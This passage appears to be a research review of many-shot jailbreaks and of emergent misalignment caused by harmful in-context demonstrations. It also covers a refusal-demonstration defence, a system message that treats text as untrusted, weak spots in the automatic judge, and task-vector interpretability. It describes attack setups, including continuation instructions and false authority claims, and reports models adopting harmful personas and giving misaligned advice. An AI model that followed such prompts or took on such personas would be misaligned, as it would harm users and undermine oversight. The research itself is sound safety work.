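*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defends against these attacks without changing the model's weights. It appends one fixed example, a harmful request with an explicit refusal, after the user's final request. When the prompt contained 32 harmful demonstrations, this lowered the share of successful attacks on one benchmark from 63.5% to 4.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

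The refusal's effect depended almost entirely on its position. In Llama's prompt, 58.0% of attacks still succeeded when the refusal was at the start, and 42.5% succeeded when it was in the middle. Anil and colleagues also found that refusals at the start worked poorly.

Chen and colleagues did not fit a power law, so it is uncertain how the added refusal affects the intercept and slope. With the refusal, success rates stayed at about 4% or less from 32 to 256 demonstrations. This could mean that the slope is flat, or that the refusal delays the rise beyond 256 demonstrations. The undefended figures are also inconsistent, since the main results for Qwen2.5-7B give 39.5% at 32 demonstrations, while a later analysis gives 22.0% at 32 and 39.5% at the longest prompts.

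Scores on general and long-document benchmarks barely changed, and refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. Neither measure covers many-shot learning of a useful task. If someone gave a model 100 examples of a new labelling scheme, the last example before the answer would also be a refusal, and a benchmark without demonstrations cannot be used to test whether this matters.

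The newest models in these experiments date from 2025. Developers' safety reports are a natural source for later models, but they may measure something different. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes long conversations with simulated adversarial users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Each conversation develops in response to the model's replies, so the earlier replies in the prompt are its own, whereas a many-shot prompt contains replies the model never gave. A model could do well in such conversations and still follow 200 invented exchanges, or the reverse.

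### Demonstrations as accumulating evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes in Bayesian terms how behaviour changes with the number of demonstrations. Each demonstration that fits a target persona, such as a psychopathic one, is evidence for that persona over the model's usual character.

In the leg-counting example, every informative demonstration multiplied the odds by 9, so the logarithm of the odds grew in proportion to the number of demonstrations. Large models learn less from each new example than from the one before. Bigelow and colleagues therefore borrow the power law and take the contribution of the nth demonstration to be proportional to n^(−α). Adding up N of these contributions gives a total proportional to N^(1−α). If p is the probability of an answer that fits the persona,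 then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + γ·N^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the log-odds before any demonstrations, and γ sets how much evidence the demonstrations carry. The last term represents activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it runs. The researchers obtained the vector by subtracting the average activations for one kind of answer from those for the other. The steering strength is m, and a measures how strongly the model responds to steering.

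For example, let b = −8, γ = 1 and α = 1/2, with no steering. The log-odds are −8 + √N, so they reach zero at 64 demonstrations, where both answers are equally likely. Below that point the usual character dominates, and above it the persona does. In general, the crossover is at

N* = (−(b + a·m) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds moves the crossover in the example from 64 demonstrations to 36. Steering and demonstrations add up in log-odds, so the effect of either on behaviour depends on how likely the behaviour already is. The same steering raises p from 0.0003 to 0.002 in an empty prompt, a change nobody would notice, and from 0.50 to 0.88 at 64 demonstrations.

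To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions on five personas. They used 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 demonstrations, and 33 steering strengths, with 100 random sets of demonstrations in each condition. Plotted against the number of demonstrations, the model's probabilities formed S-shaped curves, which steering moved left or right. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and predicted crossovers correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results. The formula also fitted a 70-billion-weight Llama model, but that model adopted the personas after only a few demonstrations.

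The formula also worked for a task with flipped labels on financial sentences (correlation 0.96). This task took many more demonstrations than the personas did. The formula worked less well for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science (0.87).

These correlations support the additive part of the account better than they support forecasts for new prompt lengths. The researchers withheld steering strengths from the fitting, not prompt lengths, so they had already fitted the formula to results at 128 demonstrations before they used it to predict other results at that length. A high correlation is also easier to obtain when many of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The formula describes averages over many prompts and fits individual prompts less well.

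The findings on steering hold only for some steering strengths and some models. Very strong steering pushed answers towards an even split between yes and no, even in long prompts. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

### Where the two curves differ

The belief-dynamics formula takes its exponent from a power law, so it is not an independent alternative to the power law. Both formulas also imply that training that only lowers a behaviour's initial probability delays the behaviour. In the example, changing b from −8 to −16 moves the crossover from 64 demonstrations to 256, the same fourfold delay as doubling C.

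Even an S shape does not distinguish between them, because a power law in −log p also looks like an S when p is plotted against the logarithm of n. They differ in how steep the S is and how it ends. The table compares two curves that both start below 0.1%.

| Demonstrations | Power law, 8n^(−1/2) | Belief dynamics, −8 + √N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0009 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
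| 36 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.61 | 0.9997 |

From 64 to 256 demonstrations, −log p halves under the power law but falls from 0.69 to 0.0003 under the belief-dynamics curve. With no demonstrations, −log p is about 8 on the belief-dynamics curve, while the power law has no finite value. Real models seem closer to the belief-dynamics curve when there are few demonstrations, since Anil and colleagues found that their results became a straight line only "with enough shots". With many demonstrations, small probabilities of refusal are hard to measure, and a floor K would also change the comparison.

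Neither formula accounts for where a demonstration appears in the prompt. If harmful demonstrations and refusals each counted as one piece of evidence, one refusal would cancel one of 32 harmful answers, wherever it appeared. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, a refusal had little effect at the start but cancelled nearly all of the harmful answers' effect at the end. The formulas describe prompts whose demonstrations all show the same kind of behaviour, and they don't reliably predict the effect of mixed demonstrations.

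### How a short test misses a transition

Suppose a model follows the right-hand column, and an auditor samples 50 answers from it at each of 1, 4 and 16 demonstrations. At 16, there is about a 40% chance that none of the 50 answers shows the behaviour. An auditor who records only the model's most probable answer will see no sign of the behaviour until 64 demonstrations, and then a complete switch to it. In practice, the switch happens at different numbers of demonstrations for different questions, so the behaviour's average rate over many questions rises more gradually than its rate on any single question.

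The auditor could predict the change by recording probabilities. At 1, 4 and 16 demonstrations the log-odds are −7, −6 and −4, which lie on a straight line when plotted against √N. The line reaches zero at 64 demonstrations. But this forecast works only because the example fixes α at 1/2. An auditor has to estimate α from the same few points, and a small error moves the crossover a long way, as it did in the forecast for the fine-tuned Llama model. Tests with few demonstrations can therefore give a warning, but a claim about prompts of 200 demonstrations needs tests at or near 200. Doubling the number of demonstrations from one test to the next (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) covers the range with few runs, and the auditor can add tests where the log-odds approach zero.

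The crossover also depends on the conditions. If a new system prompt or checkpoint raises b from −8 to −6, the crossover falls from 64 demonstrations to 36. A limit of 50 demonstrations per prompt, which was safe before the change, would no longer be safe, even though the model's answers without demonstrations would look the same in any ordinary test.

### Curves for harmless image tasks

All the curves so far come from text experiments. The image experiments in earlier sections stop at 32 demonstrations and measure accuracy, which may depend on answer format as well as on the probability of the right answer. Either formula, with suitable constants, would fit Flamingo's improvement on VQAv2 over that range.

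Other image results fit neither formula. Under both formulas, each added demonstration makes the demonstrated behaviour more likely, as long as the demonstrations agree. Yet 16 correct demonstrations made the smallest Qwen3.5 model far worse at counting circles. A long series of pictures can evidently do harm unrelated to the evidence for a rule, so the curve for an image task may combine a gain from learning with a loss from length. An evaluator can estimate the loss by adding the same number of pictures without their answers, as *TwinICL* did with 16.

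Prompt length is also a practical limit. Qwen3-VL used 256 tokens per picture in the study of altered animals, so 256 demonstrations would take up 65,536 tokens before any text. Testing the range in which text models changed most would therefore require a model that can still use its first picture after tens of thousands of tokens, and a low score with the most demonstrations could mean that it cannot.

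## Experiments on behaviour that spreads beyond the demonstrations' subject

The many-shot prompts ended with a harmful request. In tests for broad misalignment, which most researchers call emergent misalignment, the final question is harmless and is about a different subject from the examples. For example, a prompt might contain eight questions about money, each with a reckless answer, and then a question about feeling isolated after moving abroad.

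The research began with fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans.

Eight reckless answers about money fit the rules "give reckless financial advice" and "give reckless advice" equally well. The unrelated question distinguishes the two rules, as the three-legged peacock distinguished counting from recall.

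### Bad advice in the prompt

In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) showed that demonstrations alone can cause misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions. They tested models from four families (Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen). With 16 demonstrations, between 1% and 24% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the demonstrations' field, and the effect appeared with as few as two. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and explicit reasoning did not reliably prevent the effect. An instruction to put safety first lowered the rate of misaligned answers, and an instruction to put the context first raised it.

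These prompts both expose the model to harmful text and give it a series of harmful answers to continue. The operator of a search tool therefore can't infer from the results whether a retrieved web page full of bad advice would have the same effect.

### The same answers as demonstrations or as documents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated exposure to harmful answers from being prompted to continue a series of them. They presented sets of eight harmful answers about risky investments or extreme sports in two ways. In the demonstration version, each answer followed the question that had prompted it, and the prompt ended with a new question and a space for its answer. The document version presented the same answers, verbatim and in the same order, as excerpts to consult.

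For each field they drew ten sets with no examples in common, and they tried every set with 64 questions in both versions. The main model was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged each answer's alignment and coherence on scales from 0 to 100, which gave

misalignment rate = (answers with alignment below 30 and coherence of at least 50) / (all answers)

Some of the 64 questions concern quick money, physical risk or medical safety, so a bad answer to one of them might still be on the same subject as the demonstrations. Before looking at any results for individual questions, the researchers marked a strict subset of 35 questions with no connection to money, danger, health, illegality or people in acute distress. The table gives the misalignment rates.

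| Questions | Finance, demonstrations | Finance, documents | Sports, demonstrations | Sports, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Strict 35 | 28.6% | 1.1% | 31.4% | 1.4% |

Across all 64 questions, the gap between demonstrations and documents is 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. Both gaps are only slightly smaller on the strict subset, which includes questions about wishes, philosophy and creative writing.

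The gap was positive for all ten context draws in both fields. If the presentation made no difference, ten gaps in the same direction would occur about once in 500 attempts. The size of the gap varied a lot between draws, from 11 to 41 points in finance and from 20 to 44 in sports.

Some of the 35 questions are near-copies. When Liu and colleagues grouped them into 16 families and weighted each family equally, gaps of 27.9 and 27.0 points remained. They then tested 35 new questions from a public collection, using four prompt layouts fixed in advance. The gap ranged from 51 to 68 points across the layouts and fields. Rates are higher on the new questions because they were written to elicit character traits, so a rate of 30% or 60% depends on the question set as well as the model.

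The rate also depends on the scoring rule. In a later test, the same 256 answers gave a rate of 2.7% under the formula above, 4.5% if incoherent answers were left out of the denominator, and 12.9% if they could count as misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe similar problems in research on fine-tuned models, where the rate depends on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. They therefore score eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans, because models with nearly the same overall rate can have very different profiles. They also exclude test questions from the field of the training data and compare each model with one trained on good answers to the same prompts. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the strict subset serves the same purpose as this exclusion, and a comparison with good advice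 serves the same purpose as the model trained on good answers.

### What makes the model continue

The demonstration version has questions before the answers and an open space at the end, while the document version has a header that introduces the documents. Liu and colleagues changed these features step by step across eight versions, which they call a format ladder. All eight contained the same financial advice, and Gemini produced 128 answers for each.

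| Presentation of the advice | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Documents without the header | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue its pattern | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue their pattern | 68.0% |

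The question-and-answer layout by itself and the removal of the header each had almost no effect. The rate was high only when the prompt framed the task as continuation, either by leaving an open space after a series of answers or by explicitly instructing the model to continue. The previously harmless documents produced the highest rate when combined with an instruction to continue. However, the ladder used only one sample of in-context examples, so the order of the top three rates may differ with other examples.

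An instruction to continue might itself lower alignment scores, whatever the documents contain. To test this, Liu and colleagues used harmful and good advice, each with and without the instruction. The good advice was at first about half as long as the harmful advice, so they rewrote it to match each harmful item's length within two words. The table gives Gemini's rates on the strict questions.

| Advice in the documents | Instruction to continue | Finance | Sports |
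|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful | Yes | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Good | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Good | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |

More than half of the answers were misaligned when the harmful advice and the instruction were both present. The instruction had no effect when the advice was good, and the harmful advice had almost none without the instruction. An evaluation that varied only one of these factors could have found no effect.

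### Whose message the answers are in

To test the effect of message roles, Liu and colleagues put the same harmful answers into two types of genuine messages, the model's own earlier replies and tool outputs. In half the conversations, the user's final message also asked the model to continue the earlier pattern. They tested Gemini and Grok 4.1 with three context draws and the 35 new questions.

| Model and field | Own replies, neutral | Own replies, continue | Tool output, neutral | Tool output, continue |
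|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

To measure whether the role changes the effect of the instruction, they calculated an interaction:

Γ = (own replies, continue − own replies, neutral) − (tool output, continue − tool output, neutral)

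For Grok, Γ is (19.0 − 0.0) − (1.9 − 0.0), or 17.1 points, on sports and about 34 points on finance. For Gemini, Γ is close to zero in both fields. Grok continued harmful behaviour when it appeared as the model's own, but almost never when it came from a tool, whereas Gemini continued it in both cases. The evidence for Grok's difference is only suggestive, since it comes from three draws and seven groups of questions, and the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level after correction for multiple tests.

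Harmful earlier replies in the model's own name were not enough by themselves, since the rates without the instruction never exceeded 4.8% on either model. The demonstrations had a high rate without an explicit instruction, but they were all in one message that ended with an open space for the model to continue the series. The test with genuine messages ended with an ordinary user request. An auditor therefore can't assume that quoted exchanges in a prompt will have the same effect as a real conversation history, even if the text is identical.

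Retrieval gave a weaker result. The researchers retrieved eight documents for each query from a collection that was half harmful and half good. On questions about the documents' own subject, asking Gemini to follow the behaviour in the documents raised the share of unsafe answers from 1.0% to 18.8% in finance and from 2.6% to 54.5% in sports. But on the 64 broader questions, the finance documents produced only seven misaligned answers out of 256, and the difference from neutral framing was not statistically significant after correction. Mixing good documents with harmful ones may well dilute the pattern that the model continues.

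### A system message that stops it

In the same study, Liu and colleagues tested a defence that needs no retraining. They wrote user messages that contained harmful advice and an instruction to continue it, in some cases with a false claim of system authority. They sent each message to Gemini twice, unchanged, the second time with a real system message that told the model to treat the enclosed text as untrusted evidence.

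Without the system message, between 40.0% and 56.2% of answers were misaligned, depending on the field and the type of attack. With it, the judge found no misaligned answers among the 105 in each of the four conditions. A second wording of the message, for prompts that tagged the untrusted text, also reduced the rate to zero. The tags alone seem to have helped somewhat, since attacks with false authority succeeded only 13% to 16% of the time when the text was tagged.

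These attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody searched for a wording that would get past this defence. The system message also both labelled the text as evidence and carried a higher priority than the user's message, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

Like the single refusal added to many-shot prompts, the system message might interfere with learning from legitimate demonstrations. Liu and colleagues tested a simpler use of the untrusted text, in which Gemini had to find a code that appeared only there. It succeeded in all 64 trials in every defended condition.

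### What the automatic judge missed

All of these rates depend on Claude Opus 4.8's judgement, so Liu and colleagues also had people label samples of the answers, without telling them which prompts the answers came from. In the main experiment, two annotators labelled the same 320 answers, 80 from each combination of field and presentation. They agreed on 98.1%, and a third person settled the other six. By the human labels, 31.3% of answers were misaligned after finance demonstrations and 26.3% after sports demonstrations, compared with 27.5% and 26.3% by the judge's. For documents, the human labels put the rates at 0.0% and 1.3%. The judge flagged 85% of the answers that people considered misaligned and few of the others.

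The judge did much worse in a second audit of 80 answers from the experiments on roles, system messages and retrieval. One person found 34 misaligned answers, and the judge had flagged 14 of them. All 20 missed answers came from conditions with an instruction to continue or an attack. Gemini gave 11 of the sampled answers under the instruction to continue. The person marked all 11 as misaligned, while the judge had flagged two. The sample deliberately included borderline answers and ones the judge had excluded as incoherent, so these fractions don't estimate the judge's overall error rate. But they suggest that the true rates of misalignment in the active conditions are higher than the published ones.

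Missed failures matter most where the reported rate is zero. The person who audited the answers found none misaligned among the 12 from the system-message defence. If the true rate were 20%, a sample of 12 would contain no misaligned answers about 7% of the time. The audit therefore supports the claim that the defence greatly reduced misalignment, but it can't confirm that the rate is close to zero.

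### Models with little or no effect

Liu and colleagues found the effect in only some models. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers to 10.9% of questions after finance demonstrations and to none after documents. Kimi K2.5's rates differed by about one percentage point in finance, but 6.2% of its answers were misaligned after demonstrations that stated false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers after either demonstrations or documents.

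The last three results come from a quick screen with 32 answers in each condition. A model with a true rate of 5% would pass it about one time in five, even if the answers were independent. The human audits did not cover these models, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged its own answers. We can conclude that these models are much less susceptible than Gemini under these conditions, but their true rates could still be a few per cent.

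The open-weight Qwen and Mistral models tested also showed no consistent gap with up to 128 demonstrations, and most refused or became incoherent. Afonin and colleagues did find the effect in the Qwen family, though their lowest rate across all models was 1%. They also found that larger models are usually more susceptible, but this can't be extended to comparisons between companies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were among the most capable models in the later study and showed no effect, so differences in training must matter at least as much as size.

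Gemini gave misaligned answers less often when the prompt contained more than eight finance demonstrations. About 40% of its coherent answers were misaligned with two, four or eight demonstrations, 27.4% with 16, and 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. When many-shot prompts ended in harmful requests, by contrast, more demonstrations led to more harmful answers. Gemini's rate may have fallen because a long run of reckless answers is easier to recognise as a problem, but this test used a single set of examples, so their content or the length of the prompt could also explain the fall. An auditor who tested only long prompts, assuming that more demonstrations are always more dangerous, would have missed most of the effect.

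### Three explanations

One explanation is that the model adopts a role. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, reckless answers in the demonstrations are evidence that the prompt portrays a different character, and the model answers every question as that character would.

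A forum post by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gives this account some support. The researchers put harmless first-person facts about Hitler's life into the prompt, such as his birthplace and daily habits. After about ten facts, Llama 3.3 70B began to identify itself as Hitler, and its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a wider set of 38 questions, the average fell less, from about 91 to 74. Examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds caused essentially no such change, perhaps because they don't point to any well-known character. The researchers could also make the persona appear only when the question contained a marker. Similarly, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuned models whose misalignment appears only with a contextual cue.

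These results qualify the claim by Liu and colleagues that harmful content is necessary. Their experiment compared harmful content with good advice, which portrays a sensible adviser. The biographical facts contain no harmful advice but portray a harmful person. In another test by Liu and colleagues, a description of a misaligned persona, without any examples, led Gemini to give misaligned answers 68.8% of the time. The prompt may need only some evidence of a bad character, and harmful answers are one way to provide it.

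Afonin and colleagues favour a second explanation, a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context. The effects of their two instructions are consistent with this explanation, but also with role adoption, since an instruction to put safety first gives the model a reason to stay in its usual Assistant role. The need for an instruction to continue does not settle which explanation is right either. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model that simply followed instructions would behave badly when told to continue bad behaviour and well when told to continue good behaviour.

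The third explanation is ordinary generalisation, in which a learned behaviour spreads most readily to similar questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports strong evidence for this in fine-tuned models. The study measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful as this distance increased, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

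They then compared three ways to make a model behave badly. Across four models, the average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code, −0.08 with a system prompt to act evil, and +0.43 with eight demonstrations of evil answers. The demonstrations therefore did not show the pattern that supports ordinary generalisation in fine-tuning. But they answered broad questions about values and wishes rather than questions from one narrow field. The distances also appear to have been measured from the insecure code, whereas a fair test would measure them from the demonstrations.

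The published rates for Gemini allow a rough version of that test. After finance demonstrations, 30.6% of answers to all 64 questions were misaligned, as were 28.6% of answers to the strict subset of 35, which implies a rate of about 33% on the other 29. After sports demonstrations, the rates were 31.4% on the strict subset and about 33% on the rest. Questions about money, danger and health were therefore only slightly more affected than unrelated ones. This is evidence against an explanation based mainly on similarity of subject, although two groups of questions give only a crude measure of similarity.

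Demonstrations of a harmless habit could help to separate the other two explanations. Suppose every finance demonstration ended with a proverb. Proverbs don't conflict with safety training, so if such a conflict protects GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from harmful examples, these models should carry the habit over to unrelated questions. If they use proverbs only for finance, they probably take the demonstrations to apply to one subject, which could also protect them from harmful examples. If a model is instead adopting a role, changes in its account of itself should appear at the same number of demonstrations as changes in its advice, as they did in the Hitler experiment, and harmless details about a reckless person should have much the same effect as that person's advice.

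The explanations are compatible. For example, a model might adopt a role only when its tendency to follow the context outweighs its safety training. Liu and colleagues searched one open model for an internal direction that would explain the effect. They found one associated with continuing harmful text, but adjusting it did not change the model's behaviour any more clearly than adjusting unrelated directions did.

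### The missing experiment with images

No published study appears to have tested whether interleaved image demonstrations in one field cause misaligned answers to unrelated, harmless questions. The closest is *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), which instead measured whether vision-language models complied with harmful requests.

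Fine-tuning research gives some reason to expect an effect. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained a small Gemma 3 model on pictures of faces paired with racist answers. The model's misalignment score then averaged 70.7 out of 100 on unrelated questions with pictures, compared with 41.2 on text-only questions. With the fewest trainable weights, the scores were 39.1 and 1.2, so a text-only test would have shown almost no misalignment. However, the two sets contained different questions, so the pictures may not explain the whole difference.

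Liu and colleagues' design would work for images with few changes. An evaluator could present the same pictures and harmful answers either as demonstrations or as illustrated documents, then ask unrelated questions with and without a picture. Repeating the demonstrations with blank pictures would show whether the images contribute anything beyond the text.

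## Evidence from inside the model

A model's answer about an ordinary dog does not show whether it counted the legs or recalled the usual number. An evaluator with access to the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes a prompt. If an inferred rule left a recognisable trace in the activations, the evaluator could identify the rule before it caused a wrong answer.

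Some internal evidence is only observational. An attention map records how heavily the model weights each earlier token when it processes a given token, so it shows where information may flow. To test whether a component affects the answer, researchers have to intervene on the component and see whether the answer changes. They can ablate it, by switching it off or replacing its output with an average, or patch it, by inserting activations recorded on another prompt.

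### Induction heads and function vectors

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that much of in-context learning depends on attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Given the prompt "dog 4, parrot 2, dog", such a head would raise the probability of "4", because "4" followed "dog" earlier.

1. A head in an early layer adds to each token a trace of the token before it, so "4" carries a trace of "dog".
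2. At the final "dog", an induction head in a later layer attends to the token with the matching trace, which is "4".
3. The induction head copies that token's identity forward, which makes "4" a more probable next token.

Copying works even for sequences of random tokens. But if the last word is "heron", the model has no earlier match to copy from and needs a more general mechanism.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found a candidate, an internal direction that carries the task itself. To extract it, researchers

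1. record each head's average output on many prompts that demonstrate one task, such as giving opposites;
2. shuffle the answers in those prompts, so that the demonstrations no longer show the task;
3. patch the average output back into one head at a time and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes;
4. add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

Adding the resulting function vector to a prompt without demonstrations can make the model perform the task. A simpler version, the task vector, is the model's hidden state (its activations at one token) at the last arrow of "hot → cold, up → down, dark →". The researcher copies this state and inserts it at the arrow of "big →".

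Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 text models with up to 7 billion weights. Ablating either kind reduced accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations. However, heads that score high on one measure tend to score high on the other, so they also ablated each kind while sparing the top heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads this way reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads this way still reduced accuracy considerably.

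Earlier studies reached a different conclusion partly because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which depends more on induction heads. The importance of these heads also varies by task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating induction heads reduced two small models to chance at predicting artificial sequences, while ablating random heads had little effect. A component's role on one task is therefore weak evidence about its role on another.

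### Reading the inferred rule

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, tested how closely task vectors follow a model's inference. They trained small transformers on tasks with known rules, such as predicting the rolls of differently biased dice. For familiar tasks, the hidden state h was approximately

h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + … + β_Kθ_K + ν

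Here μ is the average hidden state, θₖ is the vector for task k, and ν depends on the current token. The weights β are never negative and add up to 1. As the prompt grew, the weights closely tracked the Bayesian posterior of each task. Replacing them with random weights moved the model's predictions towards the corresponding mixture of tasks, so the weights affect the output.

An evaluator could try the same on the leg-counting task, with one vector for "count" and one for "recall". But if the model had inferred "recall the usual number and add one", the two weights would still add up to 1, and the result would look like uncertainty between counting and recalling. So the evaluator also has to check how much of the hidden state the known vectors explain. A poor fit suggests that the model is using some other rule, but doesn't show which one.

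Yan and colleagues found that this happens with unfamiliar rules. In models trained on enough different tasks, hidden states for new rules were nearly perpendicular to the main task vectors. They then removed each set of directions from the hidden state, and the table shows how much of the benefit of context the model lost each time. A figure above 100% means the model did worse than it would have without context.

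| Directions removed | Dice, familiar | Dice, new | Regression, familiar | Regression, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main task vectors | 211% | 12% | 84% | −1% |
| Directions used for new rules | 4% | 96% | 3% | 85% |

Removing random directions reduced performance by only 2% to 3%, so these models use largely separate parts of the hidden state for familiar and new rules. A monitor built on task vectors for familiar rules would miss most of the activity behind a new rule.

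The evidence from pretrained models is only observational. In language models with up to 8 billion parameters, the representations of prompts for ordinary word tasks such as translation moved towards the matching task vector with more demonstrations. The representations of prompts that added an unnatural change to the words stayed nearly at right angles to the task vectors. With the personas used by Bigelow and colleagues, the weight on the demonstrated persona rose from one third to 0.95 over 128 statements.

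Some tasks may have no task vector. When Yan and colleagues hid a long string of matching brackets among random tokens, the model tracked the whole sequence of brackets so far, and its hidden state never settled into a fixed summary of the task.

### Why one vector can be too little

A single vector may be unable to represent a rule even when the model has inferred it. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that an inserted task vector acts like one demonstration blended from the originals. In linear attention, one demonstration (x, y) gives the prediction y(x·x_q) for a query x_q, which is always a multiple of y. A rule that swaps two numbers maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, 0), but no single y has both answers as multiples. Dong and colleagues confirmed that task vectors also fail on mappings of this general type in large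 language models. If inserting a vector does not reproduce a behaviour, the cause may therefore be a limitation of the method.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, derive a more exact description for vision-language models. Let a be an attention head's output when it draws only on the query, b its output when it draws only on the demonstrations, and μ the share of its attention that goes to the demonstrations. Its output on the full prompt is

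(1 − μ)a + μb = a + μ(b − a)

The demonstrations therefore add a shift vector, μ(b − a), to what the head would output without them. If a is 2, b is 6 and μ is 0.25, the shift is 1 and the output is 3. The formula is exact for a single head, but μ, a and b change with the query, so one fixed vector per task can only approximate the effect.

The method imitates the shift by training a direction for each attention head and letting its size depend on the query. The table compares this method with fixed vectors on two models. The first two columns show accuracy on VQAv2, and the last shows a caption score.

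| Method | Idefics, questions | Idefics2, questions | Idefics2, captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 29.3 | 55.4 | 40.0 |
| 32 demonstrations (8 for Idefics2) | 56.2 | 66.2 | 122.5 |
| Fixed function vector | 30.2 | 36.5 | 75.2 |
| Fixed task vector | 43.7 | 47.1 | 87.6 |
| Trained shift | 59.6 | 69.3 | 132.9 |

On Idefics2, the fixed vectors improved captions but made question answering worse than it was with no demonstrations. Their placement may be part of the problem, since *Where and What Matters* (2025) reports better results from selecting where to insert task vectors.

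The trained shift outperformed real demonstrations, but it may not have captured what they do. Its training used the correct answers to 1,000 examples as well as the hidden states that demonstrations produce. On VQAv2, it only reduced the average distance to the 32-shot hidden states from 43.0 to 30.2, so the model reached similar or better accuracy with noticeably different hidden states.

### From the demonstration pictures to the query

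*TwinICL* found that models infer and apply rules less well from pictures than from text. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (Wang and Li, 2026) looked inside models for the reason. Each of its problems contains several objects, one with an odd colour and another with an odd shape. The answers in the demonstrations show whether to name the odd colour or the odd shape. Every problem exists both as a sentence and as a picture.

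| Model | No demonstrations, text | No demonstrations, images | 4 demonstrations, text | 4 demonstrations, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 45.2% | 88.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0% | 43.6% | 80.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4% | 44.6% | 91.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0% | 48.0% | 89.7% | 78.8% |

Without demonstrations, a model that identifies every object correctly can still average only 50%, because the answer is a colour in half the problems and a shape in the other half. So the similar scores in the first two columns don't show that the models perceive pictures as well as they read sentences. With demonstrations, the models made two kinds of error more often on the image versions. They named a shape when the rule was colour, or they used the right feature but picked the wrong object.

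Wang and Li measured attention from the answer in each demonstration to the picture it describes. In the middle layers, this attention concentrated on the object that explained the answer, whether or not the model later got the query right. They take this as a sign that the model has built the mapping from picture to answer. To test whether this concentration matters, they spread attention evenly over the image tokens. Accuracy fell from 69.1% to 45.4% for the smaller Qwen model, from 78.5% to 52.2% for the larger one, and from 72.9% to 50.6% for Gemma-3-12B.

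A model that could find the odd objects but did not know which feature counted would score near 50%. But Gemma-3-27B fell to 0.0%, worse than naming either odd object at random, so the intervention probably disrupted more than the mapping in that model. A control that disturbed irrelevant image tokens to the same degree would have helped, similar to the blocking of random tokens in the study of altered animals.

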